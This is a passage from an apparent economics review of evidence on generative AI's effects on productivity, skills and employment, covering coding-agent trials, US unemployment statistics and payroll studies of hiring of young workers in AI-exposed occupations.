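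That result is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR started in August 2025. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, but they are probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Finding a willing control group gets harder as AI tools improve. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

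*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used work records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding agents increased lines of code written by 30% and code submissions by 23%, but the number of completed pieces of work hardly changed, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The extra code piled up at review, where colleagues took longer to check it and sent more of it back for changes.

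Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment either. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% across these firms' whole workforces. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%, so the study offers only weak reassurance to the people whose work the agents do.

A trial outside software had a similar result. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a lottery that gave 400 social scientists free use of Claude Code. None of the entrants already used coding agents. Over the next six months, the winners started 14% more data-based studies than the control group, but they did not submit or post more papers than that group. Papers often take longer than six months, so the extra studies may still lead to more of them.

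### Does AI narrow skill gaps?

The support studies suggest that AI helps weaker workers catch up, and early research on professional work had similar results. In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues first reported in 2023, AI improved performance by about 43% among the weaker half and 17% among the stronger half. These gains were on tasks that AI could do well, but on a task beyond its abilities, consultants with AI did worse than those without it.

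Consultants at one firm are all highly educated, so comparing them is weak evidence about the wider workforce. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education. Each had to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). With AI, the gap was 0.14, about a quarter as large. Some gap remained partly because the more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and used the tool in a more organised way.

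Other studies find that experts gain more. Cruces and colleagues cite a study by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 software developers, in which experienced developers got most of the benefit and beginners got hardly any. They also cite a trial in Kenya in which AI advice helped strong entrepreneurs and hurt weak ones. The Daniotti study conflicts with the three company trials of coding assistants. Those trials are better evidence of what the early assistants did, because access was assigned at random, but their results may not apply to newer tools or to developers outside large firms.

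Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the disagreement. A support worker answers specific questions, and the AI has been trained on many good answers to similar ones. A beginner can send one of those answers without knowing why it works, while an expert would have written something similar anyway. An entrepreneur has to decide what to ask and whether the advice suits the business. A developer on a large, old project needs to know undocumented things about the code and notice when the AI gets them wrong. In such work, experience makes the tool more useful, or at least less harmful. This explanation fits most of the results, but no experiment has tested it separately, and the studies also used different tools and measured different outcomes. It may also become outdated quickly, since better models need less correction.

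Narrowing the productivity gap between workers does not always benefit them. In the American support study, the least productive fifth of workers went from resolving about 1.4 problems an hour to 1.9 with AI. If an expert resolved 2.8 with or without AI, she would go from doing the work of two of them to that of about one and a half. Her employer might hire beginners it would once have turned away, but it might also stop paying extra for experience.

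### Does the skill last without the tool?

AI could do part of the job of a training course if people learn from it while they work, but those who merely copy its answers learn little and depend on whoever supplies the tool. The best workplace evidence comes from technical faults that cut off the AI at the American software company. During these outages, workers who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than before they got it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. Only workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. The outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

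In the Argentine experiment, participants answered further questions without AI straight after the main task. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than similar people who had not, but still scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than more educated AI users. Heavy use of AI produced good emails even from people who made little effort, but people did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard on the task. Because these questions concerned the same business problem, they tested understanding of that problem more than any general skill.

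Coding agents may be worse for learning because they leave the user less to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (*(Im)Paired Programming*, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a website. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group built better websites in less time but understood their own code much less well. When everyone then had to extend their website using only the chatbot, the agent group did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first websites were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

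With the agent, novices produced code as accurate as experts' code but understood less of it. Students who pasted in the instructions and accepted every edit understood the least. An employer or retraining teacher who looks only at finished work could no longer tell novices from experts. A course that uses AI would therefore need to make trainees attempt the work themselves and test them without the tool.

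### Why higher productivity does not settle what happens to jobs

A support worker who resolves 15% more problems may be promoted, keep the same job or end up on a smaller team. If the number of customer problems stays fixed, 87 people with AI can do the work of 100 without it. How much cheaper service would increase demand depends on price elasticity, which no trial of individual workers measures.

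The company would not need to dismiss anyone. Industry estimates suggest that about 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year. At that rate, a team of 100 would shrink to 87 in less than three months if the company stopped hiring. It might take a little longer, because the AI made newer workers less likely to quit. The 13 people the company would otherwise have hired would lose out.

The experiments exclude those 13 people because they follow only workers who already have jobs. Comparing colleagues with and without a tool also misses anything that affects both groups, such as a company-wide hiring freeze. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or the company's overall demand for labour, and warn that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by developing AI that replaces them. Brookings notes that fewer than a fifth of US firms were using AI when it reviewed the evidence,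 so the published results come from early adopters.

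## What national statistics show about AI and unemployment

National surveys cover people with and without jobs, so they can include applicants whom a company no longer hires and who don't appear in its trials. In the United States, these surveys show little unemployment. The rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October 2026 and was 4.1% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It fell to 4.0% in November.

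The November fall in the unemployment rate may have had little to do with people finding work. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month and the labour force (everyone working or looking for work) shrank by about 178,000. In October, 7.07 million of the 170.68 million people in the labour force were unemployed, which is 4.14%. If 178,000 of those unemployed people had stopped looking for work, the rate would have dropped to 4.04% without anyone finding a job.

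Economists disagree about how healthy this labour market is. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks most people who want a job have one, so employers have few people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union sees a "low hire, low fire" economy with few openings. Retraining displaced workers is easier to justify if Weinberg is right, because employers would be short of people. The unemployment rate can't settle the disagreement. The labour force is hardly growing, so the number of new jobs needed to keep the rate steady may be close to zero, according to economists cited in *'Welcome to the new zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

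### Comparing exposed and unexposed workers

Researchers look for an effect of AI by checking whether unemployment has risen more since ChatGPT's release among workers in exposed occupations than among other workers. They usually use the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 US households a month. They give each person the exposure score of their occupation, or their last one if they are unemployed, and group people by score. Researchers use the same difference-in-differences method to study a tool's rollout within a firm, but in the national data nobody controls who gets the AI.

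In *What is really happening to jobs?*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) compares unemployment among workers with different levels of exposure to AI, using Felten's ability-based measure. Between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. SIEPR concludes that the labour market has weakened across the board and that AI's effect on total employment is probably small.

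Other comparisons mostly agree, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, which found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) re-estimates this comparison, putting the rise in exposed workers' unemployment relative to the comparison group at 0.21 points, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58. An analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale University, updated on 14 October, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). SIEPR also cites a large Danish study in which AI changed how people spent their working time, but not their employment, hours or earnings.

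All these comparisons assume that exposed and unexposed workers would have fared similarly without AI, which is doubtful. The least exposed workers include builders and restaurant staff, whose jobs depend heavily on the business cycle. If a slowdown put builders out of work while AI did the same to analysts, unemployment could rise equally in both groups and the comparison would miss AI's effect. Researchers could also attribute job losses to AI that had other causes. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. SIEPR cites two papers that date the fall in hiring in exposed occupations to the months between the first rate rise and ChatGPT's release.

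Comparing percentage points can also mislead when the groups start from different rates. Suppose 2% of exposed workers and 5% of unexposed workers were unemployed in 2022. (These figures are invented, but graduates do have lower unemployment than other workers.) The increases SIEPR reported would then have raised unemployment by 39% among exposed workers but only 17% among unexposed workers.

Employment in occupations more exposed to AI may also have been growing more slowly before AI could have affected it. Meng and Chen found that across 686 US occupations, employment grew about 2.7% less between May 2022 and May 2025 for each additional standard deviation of exposure to AI. The difference was already about 1.6% between 2016 and 2019, though that estimate is just about compatible with zero. When they compared occupations only within the same broad family, such as office work, the recent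 difference shrank to 0.7% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The method also leaves out people who have never had a job, because they have no last occupation. In October, 778,000 unemployed people, or 11% of the total, were entering the labour force for the first time. This omission is serious if AI mainly keeps people from getting their first job.

### Longer searches, not more layoffs

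Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports less reassuring results than SIEPR. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, though they aren't losing or leaving jobs any faster than before.

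A simple formula shows how unemployment can rise without extra layoffs. Let s be the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and f the share of unemployed people who find a job. If nobody enters or leaves the labour force, the unemployment rate settles at

unemployment rate = s / (s + f).

With s at 1.2% and f at 28%, the rate is 4.1%. If f drops to 25% and s stays the same, the rate rises to 4.6%. (Again, the inputs are only for illustration.)

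Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* that almost all of the recent rise in unemployment is due to people leaving unemployment more slowly. The slowdown has been unusually sharp for people with stable careers, who are almost always employed. Between November 2022 and September 2025, their monthly chance of finding a job when unemployed fell by 13 percentage points. Among people who are firmly in the labour force but lose their jobs more often, it fell by only 2 points. In the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, the falls for the two groups were 19 and 10 points.

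Since 2023 the chance of finding a job has fallen most in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programming, financial analysis and engineering. The steepest fall was among people with stable careers in those occupations, but they make up a small part of the unemployed. The rate at which people left unemployment fell between July 2023 and March 2026, and *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes at most about a third of that fall to this group and about half to less exposed workers.

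Borovičková and Macaluso go further than their evidence allows when they attribute the extra decline among exposed workers to AI. They note that a similar gap opened briefly in the early 2000s and link it to the spread of personal computers. But the dot-com crash also put many programmers out of work then, and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology could have had a similar effect after 2022.

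Their policy argument is better supported. They argue that retraining aimed at exposed occupations could reach an important group of unemployed people, but would not help with the larger part of the slowdown, which affects workers whose jobs have little to do with AI. If long job searches are the main problem, help with finding vacancies may matter as much as new skills.

### The missing white-collar jobs

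In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, compared white-collar employment with a projection of its 2005–19 trend. The trend implies about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual total of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers think the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", so they would not appear in layoff figures.

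They also caution that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. The timing supports that caution, because April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around AI.

The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs also depends heavily on the assumption that, without AI, employment would have kept growing at its 2005–19 rate. If growth after 2019 would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower anyway, no jobs are missing. Slower growth is plausible because the US labour force shrank by about a million over the past year, so the supply of new workers behind the earlier trend no longer exists. But a shortage of workers doesn't explain why white-collar jobs declined while others grew.

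More recent figures are mixed. Professional and business services added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. That group includes many white-collar workers, but also cleaners and temporary staff. Software developers are among the workers most exposed to AI, yet SIEPR reports that online job advertisements for them grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026. Advertisements don't always lead to hires, and some may require experience that beginners lack.

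### What a null result rules out

Most of the comparisons above found no clear effect of AI, but that doesn't mean the effect is zero or even small. A survey can only narrow the effect down to a range, called a confidence interval. Economists call a result null when this range includes zero, but the range may also include large effects.

Meng and Chen work out how much displacement is still possible. They recalculated two published employment comparisons from the Current Population Survey, one of them the Budget Lab's. For that one, the argument runs as follows:

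1. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI. They reported that it saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. Over the period of the comparison, each hour of use saved about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes.
2. Suppose employers turned all the time saved into lower employment. Each hour of AI use would then remove 0.36 hours' worth of employment. This is the benchmark.
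3. The survey's confidence interval allows a loss of up to 0.39 hours' worth of employment for each hour of AI use.
4. Since 0.39 is more than 0.36, the survey cannot exclude the possibility that all the saved time became fewer jobs.

In symbols, the model is

change in log employment = −q × share of work time done with AI,

where q is the loss per unit of AI time. For small changes, a change in log employment is almost the same as a percentage change. Take an occupation in which people do 10% of their work with AI. If all the saved time became job losses (q = 0.36), employment would fall by about 3.5%. The survey can rule out only losses above 3.8%, which corresponds to q = 0.39.

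Nationally, 1.4% to 2.2% of October's employment would be 2.3 to 3.6 million jobs. This conversion is rough because it treats hours as jobs and ignores any jobs that AI creates elsewhere. The survey is compatible with a loss on this scale and with no loss at all, so its null result is weak reassurance but not evidence that the loss happened.

The other comparison, based on work by Bharat Chandar, rules out even less, with an upper bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35. When Meng and Chen adjusted the Budget Lab comparison for the trend between 2015 and 2019, its upper bound fell to 0.38, still above the benchmark.

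These bounds rest on several assumptions:

- Hours of AI use are proportional to an occupation's observed exposure.
- An hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation.
- Exposed and unexposed occupations would have followed similar trends without AI.
- AI's effects on exposed occupations don't spill over into the others. If displaced analysts take jobs in shops, for example, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, and the gap exaggerates the loss.
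- The workers who reported their AI use resemble those in the employment survey.

How much the surveys can rule out depends most on the assumption about hours. If AI use differed between occupations at least 10% more than exposure does, the Budget Lab comparison would be just precise enough to rule out full conversion into job losses. But across 22 broad occupational groups, use seems to differ much less than exposure. If that is also true of individual occupations, the survey compares heavy users with fairly heavy users, and it rules out even less than the bound of 0.39 suggests. Meng and Chen don't rely on this relationship, because an average across broad groups may not hold within them. They also acknowledge that they made several choices about the calculation after seeing the results.

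Better statistics could narrow the range. The most useful addition would be a survey of both employment and hours of AI use in each occupation, so that researchers would no longer have to infer one from the other.

### What the unemployment rate misses

The United States counts people as unemployed if they did no work in the survey week, were available for work and had actively looked for a job in the past four weeks. (People waiting to return from a temporary layoff don't need to have looked.) In October, another 6.0 million people wanted a job but did not meet these conditions, including 448,000 who had looked within the past year but given up because they believed there was no job for them. Counting all 6.0 million as unemployed would raise the rate from 4.1% to about 7.4%. Neither group's size changed much in October, so these figures are not evidence of a sudden effect of AI.

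The official unemployment rate can also leave out people who never get a first job. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) therefore adds graduates who said they wanted a job but were not looking, which raises unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 by nearly two percentage points. Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in summer 2026 over previous summers. Unemployment among recent graduates also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

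That is useful evidence, since summer is when most graduates start looking for work and their unemployment is highest. But it covers graduates in general, so a fall in hiring for a few exposed occupations might not show in the average if those graduates took other jobs. Payroll records of young workers do show such a fall. Massenkoff and McCrory's survey data also contain tentative signs of it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

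Lower pay doesn't affect the unemployment rate either. If a bookkeeper who earned $30 an hour loses her job and finds one in a shop at $19, she counts as unemployed only while she is searching. Once she starts at the shop, she counts as employed, though she has lost more than a third of her hourly pay. The same would be true if the shop gave her only a few hours a week. In October, 4.8 million Americans worked part time because their employer had cut their hours or they could not find full-time work, 339,000 more than in September.

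Pay has also fallen behind prices. In the year to November 2026, hourly wages rose by 3.0% and prices by about 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought roughly 0.7% less than a year before. The wage figure covers both workers exposed to AI and those who aren't, so it cannot show whether AI is holding wages down.

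## The fall in hiring of young workers in exposed jobs

The Current Population Survey reaches too few people to show what is happening to groups as small as 23-year-old programmers, but payroll records can. ADP, the largest US payroll company, serves firms with over 26 million workers. Three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used a sample of its records for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Much of the debate about AI and entry-level jobs is about this study, which they first released in August 2025 and revised a year later.

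### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed set of firms, known as a balanced panel, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This prevents companies that switch to or from ADP from creating a false rise or fall in employment. Together, the firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorts occupations into fifths by their Eloundou score and tracks employment in each fifth by age.

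Employment across all ages in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of mass displacement overall. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths, while it rose by about 10% in the other three. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

This gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and the drop in highly exposed occupations was no smaller than in those with little exposure. Base pay has hardly diverged between these occupations, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

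The way people use AI also seems to matter. Using Anthropic's data on Claude, the study finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use leaned towards automation. This link weakens steadily with age. There is no such link for augmentation among the young, and among workers over 40 augmentation is associated with slightly faster employment growth. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because most rival explanations don't predict it.

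The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's public dashboard, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), updates the main results every month. Its version of the sample covers 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. Among software developers and customer service representatives, employment has dropped for the youngest workers and grown for older ones. Among home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, employment has grown most for the youngest. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% a year for young men.

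### What the 19% figure means

The August 2026 version puts the gap at 19%. For every 100 young workers in the two most exposed fifths of jobs in November 2022, there were 89 by June 2026. If their numbers had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs, there would have been 110, and 89 is about 19% below that.

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by 11%, and the rest of the 19% gap comes from growth in other jobs. Some of that growth may come from people who took another job because they could not get an exposed one, in which case the 19% figure overstates the damage.

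The 19% figure compares two groups of occupations that differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, so it is not an estimate of AI's effect. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results descriptive patterns.

The 19% decline can't be compared directly with the 13% and 16% declines that earlier versions of the study reported. Those came from a regression that compared jobs within the same firm to remove anything that affected a whole company, and the 19% figure doesn't include that adjustment. Without it, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in a year.

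The within-firm results have become less certain. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data and reapplied the original sample rules, the estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the next fifth stayed at about 12%. With looser rules, both estimates are negative and significant. Because the results depend so much on which firms the sample includes, they are not a sufficient basis for policy on their own.

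### Interest rates

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, blame the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises for the fall in hiring. The Fed raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet report that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release.

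They also find it implausible that firms reorganised so quickly. Almost half of the early decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only released the interface that lets companies build on ChatGPT's models that March, and the business version of ChatGPT didn't come out until August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

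Their explanation for why the young suffered most is that a general hiring freeze can shrink the youngest age group even when employers aren't targeting beginners. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Consistent with this explanation, advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

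The argument against blaming interest rates is that the jobs exposed to AI are not the ones that rates usually hit. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for each occupation's past sensitivity to rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stays at 18 points. This test is weaker than it sounds because the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software firms and banks.

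A better reply to the interest-rate explanation is that rates stabilised and then fell, while the gap kept growing until at least June 2026. But the timing also counts against the AI explanation. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) concedes that the decline within firms becomes significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

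The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Higher interest rates are a good explanation for much of what happened in 2022 and 2023, but they fit 2025 and 2026 poorly. In *You're (not) Hired*, a study for the US Census Bureau, Tucker (2026) estimates that changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment up to mid-2025.

### Trends from before ChatGPT

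Exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT. They did well early in the pandemic, when office staff, unlike waiters, could work from home. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain, and that this reversal was complete by November 2022. A return to normal cannot explain the other 17 points, which took young workers' relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

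That is a fair argument, but the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. It ran at roughly 5 to 6 points a year before the release and a little under 5 afterwards. The case that AI is responsible therefore depends on hiring otherwise having stopped falling at its old level, which is possible but cannot be observed.

### Education, technology firms and remote work

Differences in education are the strongest challenge to the AI explanation. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, while no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so comparing the two groups largely means comparing graduates with non-graduates. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the study's gap from 18 points to 9. In the panel that starts in 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.

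If something else has hurt young graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, the smaller figure, which adjusts for education, is closer to AI's effect. But universities mostly teach codified knowledge, the kind language models reproduce best, so adjusting for education might remove part of AI's effect. Among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed still lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, so education is unlikely to explain all of the decline.

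Overhiring at technology firms is easier to dismiss as an explanation, because the result is almost the same when computer occupations are excluded and only slightly smaller when technology companies are excluded.

Remote work is hard to rule out as a cause of the fall in junior hiring. Beginners may learn less when their colleagues are at home, which makes them less worth hiring, and the jobs that people can do from home are often the ones exposed to AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work explained the fall that others had attributed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the ADP data and got the opposite result. By 2025, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.1 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. Adjusting for remote work increased that fall to 1.5 points. The two studies use different data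 and define "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age.

In the ADP data, employment growth has also been slower among young workers in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work can't easily explain that. But it may still matter for graduates in general, and economists at the New York Fed, quoted by Axios, think it has "meaningfully contributed" to graduates' recent difficulties.

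### How well the sample represents the country

Compared with the American economy, ADP's sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops and restaurants. It also includes few firms with under ten workers. If young people whom large companies no longer hire are joining start-ups, the data would show the fall in hiring but miss their new jobs.

To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In that survey, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The 2-point difference could be due to chance.

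The two sources disagree mostly about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young employment growing much faster in exposed jobs and the ADP payroll data show it growing a little more slowly. In professional services, information and finance, they nearly match, with gaps of 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. A change in how the Census Bureau accounts for immigration may have distorted the survey, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The fall looks real in private white-collar work, but on this evidence 19% would be far too high as a national figure.

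### Evidence from other data

Tucker used records that match employers with their employees, which cover the economy much more fully than one payroll company does. The records identify industries rather than occupations, so Tucker ranked each combination of industry and state by its exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. The fall was mainly due to reduced hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but Tucker attributes this to the smaller number of young workers already employed. If a firm with 100 young workers hires 20 a year, its hiring rate is 20%. If it later has 80 and hires 16, the rate is again 20%, even though it hired four fewer people.

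Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger took a more direct approach, using American CVs and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of the study, junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms relative to the others, while senior employment hardly changed. In their advertisements for junior staff, adopting firms also removed tasks that AI can do. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. In Denmark, the decline among young workers was unrelated to whether their employers encouraged the use of AI.

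The historical record gives more reason for caution. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) ranks industries by today's exposure scores and looks at what happened to them after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before language models. It uses the same government records as Tucker. The table gives changes in employment in log points, which can be subtracted from one another and are close to percentages when changes are small.

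| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Young gap minus older gap | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The last row shows the gap between exposed and other industries among young workers minus the same gap among older workers. This difference is about as large now as it was after both recessions, so a large relative fall among young workers in exposed industries is not specific to AI.

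Young people may be hit harder because they depend on new vacancies, while experienced workers can stay where they are. In a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, young adults are often the first to suffer, according to the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026). But there has been no recession since 2022, and older workers' employment in exposed industries has not fallen as it did after 2001 and 2008. Something other than an ordinary slump seems to be holding back the young, though the table doesn't show what.

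Meng and Chen also looked for the gap in the Current Population Survey. They found almost none before July 2025 and a gap of about 12% from then until September 2026. It came from growth in other jobs, while the number of young people in exposed jobs stayed level. The gap almost vanished when they gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight. The survey gives the ADP study some support, but much less than the employer records do.

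### Fewer hires without more unemployment

Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026, despite the fall in hiring. Fairlie and Wu had expected the class of 2026 to be the first to graduate when workplaces used AI widely. The only link they found was that unemployment was somewhat higher in occupations that people can do from home.

Unemployment can stay steady while hiring into exposed jobs falls, because many people who miss out on those jobs take different ones. Of every 100 young workers in the ADP sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. By June 2026, there were six fewer in those occupations and four more in the others, so the total fell by only two.

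A student who graduates with a job offer enters work from outside the labour force, without ever being unemployed. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* finds that fewer people now make this direct move into exposed occupations, and that this explains most of the fall in young workers' employment there. Layoffs and longer searches by the unemployed explain much less. If the student instead stays at university or puts off looking for work, employment is lower but unemployment doesn't rise.

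The number of jobs involved is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in November 2022. An 11% fall among the 57% of them in exposed jobs comes to about 0.5% of all jobs, before subtracting those who found other work.

Weak hiring can raise unemployment when young people keep looking for work. In Canada, it accounts for more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment, according to *The Weakest Link*. Unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6% in the New York Fed's December 2025 figures, compared with 4.2% for all workers, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. Before the pandemic, graduates almost always had the lower rate. But this reversal is weak evidence about AI, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of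 2026* takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the main cause.

### Lost first rungs and the cost of a bad start

A first job pays a wage and teaches people the work. Firms use entry-level posts to find out who is good, to teach their own routines and to build up a pool of people to promote. When a firm stops filling them, it protects its existing staff at the expense of outsiders. It also loses future senior staff, since a bank that doesn't hire a junior analyst in 2026 can't promote that person to senior analyst by 2036. Garicano and Rayo's model describes how this arrangement can break down, and the payroll data fit the model but don't confirm it. Meng and Chen stress that they don't observe first jobs, training or later careers, so nobody yet knows whether these young people have lost their way into a career or are starting one by another route.

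Past recessions give some idea of how much pay young people lose when they start work in a weak job market. In a 2012 study of Canadian graduates, Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that a typical recession, which raised unemployment by 5 percentage points, lowered new graduates' earnings by about 9% at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. If it shrinks in a straight line, it adds up to a little under half a year's pay. Graduates caught up largely by moving to better employers, and those from less advantaged groups caught up more slowly or not at all. Lisa Kahn's 2010 study of white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989 found losses that lasted for most of two decades.

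These estimates may be too high or too low for young people today. The job market of 2026 is much stronger than in a typical recession, which suggests smaller losses. But graduates in those studies recovered because employers started hiring again. If AI has permanently taken over the work that beginners used to do, there may be no better job to move to five years on. Training would then have to provide the experience that beginners used to get at work, as well as teach them. Programmes for displaced workers or existing staff would miss most of the young people affected, because they were never hired.

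## Firms that use AI and the job cuts they attribute to it

Payroll records show a worker's age and occupation, but not whether her employer uses AI. If AI is why firms hire fewer young programmers, firms that use it should have reduced that hiring more than firms that don't. Comparing the two groups also helps separate AI's effect from some other possible causes, such as higher interest rates or a weaker graduating class, which should affect both.

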